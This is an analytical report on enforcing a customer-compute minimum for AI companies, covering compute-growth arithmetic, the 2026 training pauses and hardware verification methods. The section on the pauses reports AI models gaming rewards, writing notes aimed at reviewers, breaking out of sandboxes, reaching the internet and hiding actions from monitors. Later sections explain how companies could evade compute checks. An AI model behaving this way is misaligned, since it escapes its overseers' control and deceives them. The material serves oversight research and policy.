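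Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with human labour and compute held fixed. Research makes algorithms more efficient, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. But past discoveries can make new ones harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself if, after accounting for all these effects, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%.

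Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the real figure since the launch of coding agents is 9%. If that is right, progress at a company with a fixed amount of compute and no additional staff would slow over time. But the 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and there is evidence that the figure has been rising. A cap on research compute that works well today might not prevent acceleration in a few years.

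*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The paper tests part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that models with more training compute can complete longer tasks, with a similar pattern in both families. The paper's model also treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a speed-up from AI labour alone. Comparing finished models can't test that assumption.

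Forecasts of rapid progress do not seem to depend on the most speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simpler version with deliberately conservative assumptions. In its median case, AI still automates more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, provided that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. A rule that slowed the growth of research compute would undermine that condition, but one that only lowered the amount of compute might postpone the date without changing the trend.

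### A share of a growing total

A minimum share for customers lowers the level of research compute but doesn't stop its growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Suppose a company's compute also triples every year. If the rule cuts its research compute from 60 units to 30, growth brings it back to 60 after about 7.6 months. If the rule cuts it to 10, the recovery takes about 20 months. These times are arithmetic (log 2 ÷ log 3 and log 6 ÷ log 3, in years), not forecasts.

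The company is still behind when it returns to 60 units. Without the rule, it would have had 120 units by then in the first case and 360 in the second. Its research compute stays at half or a sixth of what it would otherwise have been, which keeps it 7.6 or 20 months behind.

Research also builds on earlier work, so the effect of the cut appears gradually. One way to measure the delay is to add up all the research compute a company has ever used, then work out how much earlier it would have reached that total without the rule. The table gives this delay for the two shares, and for caps that hold research at 30 or 10 units however many chips the company buys. The calculation assumes that compute has always tripled yearly, and ignores any change in how much researchers achieve with each chip.

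| Limit on research | Delay after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of compute | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months | Levels off at 7.6 months |
| 10% of compute | 9 months | 15 months | 18 months | Levels off at about 20 months |
| Cap of 30 units | 7 months | 16 months | 25 months | Keeps growing |
| Cap of 10 units | 10 months | 21 months | 31 months | Keeps growing |

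The AI Futures Project thinks the US alone could manage a slowdown of only about a year. Over that period, a strict percentage rule delays AI progress nearly as much as a strict cap. After three years, the cap has caused much more delay. The third year of a percentage rule adds only one to three months, even though companies must still use most of their chips to serve customers.

Barnett's figures support the same conclusion. If the resources needed for a major new method double every year while a company's research compute triples, each new method takes a smaller share of that compute under a percentage rule. A method that takes 1 of the company's 10 research units now would take 2 of 30 a year later. Under a fixed cap of 10 units, one such method would use the whole allowance after a little over three years.

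A government could make the percentage work like a cap by raising it as total compute grows. To hold research at 30 units while total compute tripled every year, it would need to raise the customer minimum from 70% to 90% after one year and to almost 97% after two. With an adjustable cap like Calero's, officials would choose how fast research compute grows and would not need to change a percentage every time companies bought more chips than expected.

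In the AI Futures Model, stopping compute growth early can delay AI progress by many years. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the Automated Coder milestone normally arrives in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delays it by only about a year, because most of the necessary chips and research already exist by then. Even with this later stop, getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes four years, compared with 1.33 years in the normal run.

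Growth in computing power may slow even without the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects that they could run out of room to do this within a few years. Their growth would then depend on growth in world production, and spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If the company's compute only doubled each year, research compute cut from 60 units to 30 would take 12 months to recover, and research compute cut to 10 would take 31 months. The rule would then cause longer delays, although AI progress would probably be slower by that point anyway.

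### Revenue and more chips

The calculations so far assume that the rule doesn't change how fast a company buys chips, but extra revenue from customers could pay for more chips. In early 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Epoch AI links the two leading companies' growing revenue and funding to their ability to secure more chips.

Suppose the extra sales let the company multiply its compute by 3.5 each year instead of 3. Research compute cut from 60 units to 30 would return to 60 after about 6.6 months, only a month sooner than if compute tripled each year. It would take about four and a half years to reach the level the company would have had without the rule. After a cut to 10 units, that would take more than eleven years. The extra revenue would therefore offset little of the cut over the year or so that the US might slow down alone.

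New chips also take time to arrive. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch, includes investment in computing power and the cost of expanding capacity quickly. Anthropic orders its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so money from extra sales under a new rule would mostly buy chips for the following year or later, unless the company paid high prices for short-term rentals. If all the leading companies tried to rent at once, competition for the limited supply would push the price up.

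If price cuts reduced the company's revenue, it would instead buy chips more slowly. Investors who fund an AI company partly because they expect better models might also offer less money if the government slowed development. If compute then grew by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 3, research compute cut from 60 units to 30 would take about nine months to recover, and the company would fall further behind where it would have been without the rule every year the rule lasted.

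## What the training pauses of 2026 show

All these projections assume that a company can cut its research without affecting its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2026, when each stopped part of its training for days or weeks. Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies, which disclosed much more about the training they stopped than about what happened to the chips.

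### Anthropic's interruptions in the spring

Anthropic had interrupted its work several times before either company announced a pause. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding many caveats. Anthropic returned to a copy saved before this behaviour began, changed the training tasks and continued.

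In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month. An environment is the task, tools and scoring program a model practises with. New ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. During the freeze, Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using, and put those back only after fixing them. It does not say whether training also stopped.

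That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pre-training and reinforcement learning for similar work. Product teams stopped developing most new features, but Anthropic mentions no cut to existing service. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. A rule about compute would not have required these changes, because they mostly concerned what people worked on.

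Anthropic also delayed a release. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reported Dario Amodei's statement that the company had held Mythos back for four months. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company a good part of a lead of several months. Delaying a release has almost the opposite effect of an external-inference minimum, because customers wait for the stronger model while the company remains free to train the next one.

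### OpenAI's pause in August

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first restricted inference. It stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a safer way to execute code, then reviewed jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

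A second concern was Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI said Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy calls Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed the model's development and voluntarily told the White House. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing at this level. Anthropic had dropped a similar commitment in February.

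On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave no start or end dates. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead.

Customers kept their service. Forlini reported that work on products and other research continued, and tbreak, a regional technology site, noted that OpenAI's servers in the United Arab Emirates would keep running models for customers there. OpenAI does not say how it used the freed chips. It moved safety and alignment jobs to its more secure systems first, so those jobs may have used some of the freed capacity. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so many of the chips could probably have served customers, but OpenAI does not claim that customers got any extra capacity.

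The company says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 implies that OpenAI spent about $300 million on research compute every two weeks that year. The investigation was cheap by comparison, so most of the cost of the pause must have come from lost research time and rebuilding systems.

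The new monitoring requires extra compute on an ongoing basis. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored in training and testing. The AI Futures Project's two minimums leave 5 of every 100 units of compute for capability research. Monitoring would take about 0.8 of those 5 units if all of that research were monitored inference.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI both wrote the requirements and decided that it had met them. tbreak reported that Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge dismissed the August announcement as "safety by press release" and questioned whether a company's own measures are enough without government supervision.

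### Anthropic's pause in August

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August. Its models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during hacking tests in which their usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. These incidents became public in July and early August. Anthropic stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

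Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading AI company to reveal a training pause. The pause was narrow, applying only to some environments, and was mostly over by the time Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Before resuming, Anthropic built a classifier to catch models probing or escaping their environments, and adapted it so that training would not teach a model to evade it. Some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

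Anthropic mentions no new limits for ordinary customers, and the models they use have safeguards against hacking. It does not say what the pause cost, how much compute was involved, or where that compute went.

With the announcement, Anthropic published an experiment on a model organism (a deliberately flawed model). A 100% customer minimum would rule out this kind of work. Researchers trained the model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company concluded that a lot of cheating in training can lead a model to do harm to finish a task.

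### OpenAI's pause in September

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped inference that let them use tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September.

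Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, escaped their sandboxes, and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It also barred internet access during training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The tests needed AI agents with tools, so either the pause had exceptions or OpenAI used weaker models for the tests.

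Customers probably kept their service, though this is less certain than for August. The news reports mention no interruption for them, and OpenAI's statement about resuming refers only to internal inference. OpenAI has not explained what happened to the freed compute. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", again without a figure.

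OpenAI restricted inference because the danger came from running the models. A model with tools can break into a computer during a training rollout, a safety test or a task for an engineer. A rule that moves chips from research to customers means that models run less inside the company and more outside it.

That could still be an improvement, because customers' models have safeguards that companies sometimes remove for research and testing. OpenAI tested its customer safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in and believes they would have prevented it, though this is the company's judgement of its own product. In October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected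 its customer safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. If the safeguards on a released model failed, a company might have to restrict customers' use as well, and a customer minimum would penalise it for doing so.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's next delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced it on 30 November in an essay he presented as the second part of his September call for a slowdown. The company had postponed the start of pre-training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect its models from theft and to make their behaviour more reliable.

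Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mainly from its reinforcement-learning, pre-training and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Taking people from inference teams may slow improvements to the service, so even a pause in training can have some effect on customers.

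Anthropic kept selling its existing models and announced two new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. It postponed the general release of some others that did not yet meet its standards, and limited its own use of one model while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Smaller research projects also continued. Anthropic does not say how it is using the chips intended for the big training run in the meantime. If researchers use them for experiments, that run can include anything they discover by January, and the delay may set progress back by less than six weeks.

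Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart, but he gives no financial cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain some of the rise.

The newsletter mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. But there is some evidence for the delay. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying a pre-training run by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The delay was still running in early December. Amodei says the company will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January, so Anthropic will again decide for itself when to resume.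 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic is also experimenting with a short version of the nine-month rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances its capabilities, its staff may not use that model for research meant to make later models stronger. They can use it for safety and security work as soon as the company approves it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The wait gives researchers time to examine a model before they use it to help build its successor.

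The effect on the speed of research is probably small. If Anthropic finished such a model every four months, its researchers would have to work with the previous one about 12% of the time. A 90-day wait, the longest Amodei proposes for a federal law, would raise this to about 74%. Under the nine-month rule, the researchers would always be two or three models behind. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

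### How far these cases support a customer minimum

The table compares the four training pauses. In each case, the company neither published the total cost nor said how it used the freed compute.

| Pause | What stopped | Service for customers | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Continued | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | New safety and security requirements |
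| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, and some hacking tests | No interruption reported | Several weeks, longer for some environments | A new classifier and reviews |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool-using inference for the most capable models | No interruption reported | 11 days | Security tests and repairs, and a ban on internet access in training |
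| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of the next flagship model | Continued, with some releases postponed | At least six weeks | Still running in early December |

The cases show that a company can stop important training while still serving customers. This is unsurprising, since a finished model needs no further training to answer questions. But the pauses were short, so customers had little time to tire of the existing models or move to a competitor with better ones, as they might under a year-long rule.

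The pauses don't show what happens when a company has to devote more compute to serving customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said it had used a pause to raise customers' limits or cut prices, though Anthropic was still short of capacity in October. OpenAI reportedly moved 5 to 10% of its compute to safety work, but its posts about the August pause and its November statement don't mention this or say which work the compute came from. A shift of that size would roughly match the published safety share of around 5% that the AI Futures Project would start with. Such a shift would not increase the compute available to customers, and could reduce it.

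It is also hard to tell whether the pauses made the models safer. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But Astra differed from Sol in many ways, and OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which changed how it pre-trained the model. To isolate the pause's effect, OpenAI would have needed to train a similar model without a pause. For the same reason, nobody can measure how much the pauses slowed progress.

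The companies also stopped particular jobs because those jobs looked dangerous, and none set a limit on the share of compute for research. A company required to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers could keep all its riskiest training and drop some harmless experiments. A 100% minimum would have stopped the dangerous jobs, but also the training experiments and internal security tests that helped the companies find out what had gone wrong. The pauses are therefore better evidence for rules based on risk than for a fixed share of compute. Under a risk-based rule, a company must stop a dangerous job until it has fixed the problem.

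## Technical work on telling serving from training

Outsiders had to take OpenAI's and Anthropic's word for their training pauses. A government that required a company to use 70% of its compute for customers would need to check that figure itself. Researchers can already detect many kinds of training by measuring a chip's electricity use. It is much harder to tell whether a chip running a finished model is serving a customer or producing data for the next model.

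### Inference that trains models

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between inference at deployment, which serves users of a finished model, and inference during training, which helps make a better model.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how much of training can be inference. Before each move, the program ran its model thousands of times to search ahead, so it played better than the model alone. It played 25,000 games against itself this way. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves this search had favoured, and the improved model played the next batch of games.

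Companies can improve language models in a similar way. A model attempts many maths or programming problems, and the company checks the answers and keeps the good ones. For work with no single right answer, such as essays, Ord suggests having the model write many, revise them several times and keep only the best. The company can then train its next model on this *synthetic data*, meaning data that a model has produced. Rollouts are also inference during training, but the company normally uses them soon afterwards to update the model that produced them.

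A company can also save customers' conversations and train on them months later. An auditor who monitored the chips during those conversations could not have known that they would become training data. The AI Futures Project's proposed ban on training with customers' data would prevent this, but only if auditors can also check what data goes into training.

An auditor therefore needs to know what the chip was doing, who received the output and where it went afterwards. Most of the technical research deals only with what the chip was doing.

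### Records, auditors and subtraction

The simplest evidence is the records that companies already keep. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cloud companies' billing records as usable today. They show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. But each cloud company can see only its own machines, and there are no billing records for chips that an AI company owns. Ansari also finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, without an independent technical check.

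A cloud bill shows that Anthropic rented the chips, but not whether it used them to serve Claude's users or to generate rollouts for training. To find out, auditors need the company's internal logs. They can compare the logs with its sales, since paying customers have their own bills. Free users have no bills, so a company that wanted to exaggerate the share of its computing used to serve customers could more easily invent free use than paid use.

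Whistleblowers can expose a large deception. To pass off research as customer service, a company would need the engineers who schedule jobs and the researchers who use the results to stay quiet. Whistleblowers help less when staff believe that a doubtful job counts as customer service. Whistleblowing may also become less useful as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people would need to know about the deception.

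Auditors inside the company could pick jobs at random, read the code and follow the output to wherever the company stores it. Of all the checks, this comes closest to establishing who received the output and what happened to it. The auditors would need a right of access that the company cannot withdraw. No one appears to have published a test of how often they would find research hidden in customer accounts.

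Auditors can also subtract the compute that serves customers from the company's total, as Calero suggests. To measure serving, they could count the tokens that customers used, re-run a sample of requests to estimate the chip time per token, and multiply the two. Small errors matter a lot when the limit being checked is low. Suppose auditors find that a company has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for customers, each give or take 2. Between 26 and 34 units remain, which is a tolerable range if the company may keep about 30 for research. But if it must also spend 25 on published safety research, between 1 and 9 units are left for capability research, and auditors can't tell whether the company is within a limit of 5.

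### Recognising training from a chip's electricity

A chip calculates and applies changes to the model's internal numbers only during training, and software can learn to recognise these extra steps. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten model designs. But the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything.

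In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The training step that applies changes to the model was especially easy to recognise because it causes a brief dip in power. The inspector owns the probe, so the operator cannot fake its readings in software, as it could with the chip's own sensors.

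Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. The hardest disguise to detect mixed a lot of ordinary inference with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added numbers. All four made training 28% to 69% slower than normal full training. A company that hid training on 30 units of compute would therefore get about 9 to 22 units' worth of normal training.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reverses the method. The inspector records what permitted work looks like on the chip and flags everything else, so the detector needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson compares this with earlier tests, including one by Rahman and Tajdari that used the chips' own sensors.

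| Test in 2026 | Hardware | Main result | Result on the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of GPU, using their own sensors | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, with an outside probe | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule that looks for the power dip |
| Kimpson | One H200, with an outside probe | All 188 episodes of training hidden among inference detected, typically within 3 seconds | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged, but the LoRA disguise was not among those tested |

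Kimpson's monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and served a model for less than half an hour. Even at that rate, a large company with a million chips would have about 114,000 false alarms an hour, far too many for inspectors to investigate. They would have to monitor a small random sample of chips, or ignore brief alarms and investigate only the ones that lasted.

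The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in the best-hidden run and still raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have noticed nothing. Inspectors can guard against this by supervising the recording and regularly testing the monitor on disguised training.

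Kimpson used one small model on one chip. An AI company serves many models and changes them often, and inspectors would have to record each kind of work. Leaving one out causes constant false alarms. When Kimpson left out the step in which the model reads a customer's prompt, the monitor flagged every instance of that step. Recordings made on a single day also worked badly on other days.

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can already verify how much compute goes to training and how much to inference, or will soon be able to. The probe experiments support this for single chips, but not yet for whole data centres. They do not help much with a customer minimum, because a chip that generates rollouts for training is doing inference and would probably look the same as one that serves customers.

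### Limiting communication between chips

Inspectors could instead make the chips reserved for customers bad at training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the fast connections needed for training are a good place to enforce rules. During training, chips use these connections to keep sending each other *gradients*, the lists of changes to make to the model, which can take up many gigabytes. A chip that serves customers mostly receives and sends text.

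Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* looks for measures that a government could add to existing data centres in about a year. Engineers would first unplug the fast cables between *racks*, the cabinets that hold the chips. These cables carry about 400 gigabytes a second. Engineers could then connect the racks with ordinary network cables and fit each rack with a simple device that limits traffic to about 100 kilobytes a second in each direction.

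Clymer uses Google's figures to estimate how much traffic serving requires. In late 2025, Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month and had computing power equal to about 3 million H100 chips, or 30,000 racks of 100. That is roughly 6,000 tokens a second for each rack. The post gives this figure as 12 billion, which appears to be an error, because 6,000 tokens matches its estimate of 20 kilobytes a second. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would allow about five times that much text.

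The average assumes that Google spreads the work evenly over all its chips, so racks that specialise in language models would need a higher limit. Streaming services, which show an answer as the model writes it, can add about 200 bytes of packaging to every token, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). At that rate, 600 tokens of output a second would exceed the limit, so companies would have to add the packaging outside the rack to stay under it. Video would need a much higher limit.

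At 100 kilobytes a second, a 10-gigabyte gradient takes about 28 hours to send. Training a leading model takes thousands of such exchanges one after another, so a company using its normal methods would need years. But Google researchers have trained models on separate groups of chips that exchange updates about 2,000 times less often, with little loss of quality. Developers can also compress gradients about a hundredfold. Clymer thinks these techniques might get round the limit even with today's algorithms.

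Reinforcement learning is harder to stop, because racks can generate rollouts without exchanging gradients. Clymer describes a country that has agreed to stop training but keeps 5% of its chips in secret data centres. The other 95% generate rollouts, and the hidden chips use the best of them to update the model. Sending each new version of a 3-gigabyte model back to the racks takes about eight hours at the permitted speed, but Clymer thinks training could tolerate the delay.

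An American company required to use at least 70% of its chips to serve customers could cheat without secret data centres. It could openly train on the 30% left for research and have some of the other chips generate rollouts for that training. Limits on communication would therefore do little to enforce the minimum unless inspectors also checked what the racks were sending out.

### Checking the outputs

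Clymer's next proposal is to re-compute a sample of the outputs:

1. The company declares which model and software a rack is running.
2. Recording devices on the rack's cables, called network taps, keep a copy of everything that goes in and out.
3. Inspectors pick some of the recorded requests at random and run them through the declared model on a separate machine.
4. They compare the results with what the rack sent. If the rack was running a different model, such as one still in training, the outputs will not match.

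Random sampling reduces how much inspectors need to check. If 1% of a company's supposed answers to customers were fake, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one fake about 95% of the time. Inspectors would still have to recognise it. Honest outputs do not always match exactly, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change a word. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and a company could hide data in them.

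Clymer says existing prototypes leave room to hide data in about 1% of a rack's output. At the 100-kilobyte limit, that is enough for about 300 tokens of rollouts a second. This might be plenty, because a company can select the most useful rollouts before sending them, and some research suggests training works nearly as well with only the best few per cent. Clymer wants to reduce the hidden share to below 0.01%, or about 3 tokens a second.

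Recent prototypes are designed to detect someone stealing a model by hiding pieces of it in its answers, but the same hidden channel could carry rollouts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) compares answers with what the model should have produced and calculates how much hidden information could still get through. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) lets inspectors check after every response while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long they watch. In tests on four models, it quickly caught attackers who ignored the random numbers the model uses to choose its words, but some who accounted for them escaped detection for all 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

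A token takes up about 27 bits in Clymer's example, so 0.03 bits would be about 0.1% of the text. That is better than the 1% Clymer reports, but still ten times the post's target. Watching for longer might catch these slower leaks. A company could also compress its rollouts to fit more of them into the same space.

Inspectors can use proof of work and proof of memory to check whether the declared service accounts for all the work a rack could do, rather than looking for hidden data. They re-run a sample of customers' requests, record the chip time and memory used, and scale up to all the requests. If serving customers accounts for 96% of a rack's capacity, the company can use at most 4% for anything else. Clymer wants serving to account for more than 95%.

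That threshold makes sense for a country that may already be hiding about 5% of its chips, but it is too loose for the AI Futures Project's two minimums. If a company secretly used 5% of its 70 customer units for rollouts, it would gain 3.5 units. That would add 70% to the 5 units it is allowed for capability research. With the customer minimum alone, the same 3.5 units would add only about 12% to the 30 units it may keep.

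Accounting for all of a rack's capacity is harder because a company needs spare chips for busy hours, and inspectors would have to check that these chips were idle at other times. They could use a method called proof of memory, in which the chips fill their unused memory with random numbers and inspectors request some of those numbers at unpredictable moments. A chip that had used the space for something else could not return the numbers in time.

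**Memory wipes.** The same method can erase a hidden model. The inspectors have a rack fill nearly all its memory with random numbers, check that it did, and then let the company reload the approved model over a fast connection. If they did this every few minutes, a company that needed eight hours to send in a hidden model could never finish. But the check must cover more than 99.99% of the memory, and Clymer thinks it may be impractical. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Moving the storage drives out of the racks could make wiping much faster.

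Clymer expects that any one of these measures would make training with today's methods impractical if it met its threshold, and that developers would need at least a year to work around it. When Clymer wrote the post, no known prototype had met any of the thresholds. A later note in the post gives a more optimistic assessment of proof of memory and re-computation. Clymer thinks AI could find ways around the limits sooner if it is already speeding up research. Researchers might also learn a lot by training thousands of small models, each on a single rack, which would need almost no communication between racks.

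A regulator dealing with an American company could accept weaker technical checks than Clymer does, because it can interview staff, seize documents and fine the company. Inspectors cannot easily do these things in a hostile country. A check that catches half of all cheating may be enough if the penalty is large and the company would have to cheat every day.

### Inference-only retrofitting

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, combines several of these measures. Engineers would convert existing data centres so that their chips could serve models but hardly train them (*inference-only retrofitting*). They would remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the ordinary one that carries customers' requests. Network taps would record the traffic, and inspectors would re-run random samples of it. They would also wipe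 the racks' memory from time to time and allow only approved models and software back in.

A government could enforce a customer minimum by requiring 70% of a company's chips to be in converted racks. Counting racks is easier than sorting thousands of jobs into categories. The list of approved models would also stop most reinforcement learning rollouts, because the model changes constantly during training and none of its versions would be on the list.

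But the company could still use an approved model to write synthetic data, and every output would match when inspectors re-ran it. Auditors would have to trace the data to its recipient and make sure the recipient was a real customer who wasn't passing it back. The company could also no longer use the converted racks for research when few customers were online.

Nobody is known to have converted a working commercial data centre in this way. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes an inference-only conversion as the first demonstration. Engineers have yet to settle whether splitting the light in a fibre-optic cable leaves a strong enough signal for both the data centre and the tap, and whether factories can make enough secure taps in time. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, in which the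 company commits to its records before it knows which ones inspectors will choose, so it cannot rewrite unfavourable ones afterwards.

A government also has to decide what to do if the checks don't work well enough. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It, would have the chips switched off until better checks exist. Under a customer minimum, switching them off would take service away from the people the rule is meant to benefit.

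Better chips might eventually make some of this equipment unnecessary. A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip could count its operations. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. That would be too late for a rule that starts in 2027. Inspectors could also use a meter only to get a reliable total of operations, not to learn who received the output.

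### Data stockpiled before a halt

None of these checks covers work a company did before the rule began. Suppose a government announces in March that a 100% customer minimum will start in June. The company could spend the three months generating tested computer programs and solutions to maths problems as training data, and then obey the halt completely. When training resumed, it could use its research chips to train on this data straight away. A trillion tokens of text take up only about 3 terabytes, so the data could fit on a single drive.

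Some of the data would lose value during the halt. Reinforcement learning normally uses attempts by the current version of the model, and companies update that version every few minutes. Clymer thinks a delay of a few hours would do little harm, but attempts that are months old would be much less useful. Correct proofs and working programs would keep more of their value, because a company can train any later model on them.

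A regulator could reduce the advantage by giving little notice. It could also have the company register a digital fingerprint of every dataset on the day the halt begins, so that auditors could recognise any data the company made later. Data made before the halt would still be legal, though the regulator could deduct the compute used to make it from the company's later research allowance. This would require reliable records from before the rule existed.

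A standing 70% minimum has a milder form of the same problem. A company with a large stock of synthetic data could use more of its remaining 30 units for training and experiments until it needed new data.

### Customers' privacy

To re-compute a customer's answer, inspectors need the customer's question, which might be about an illness or a company's unreleased product. Random sampling limits how many conversations inspectors need, but the taps would still have to record every conversation first. MIRI's design re-runs the samples on machines with no connection to the outside world, so the conversations cannot easily leak. The design might later use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which would let a company prove mathematically that it ran the right model without revealing the conversation.

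*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use and finds that 15 already rely on technology in commercial service. But they work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a government that wants to cheat. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users much more than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on it is underdeveloped.

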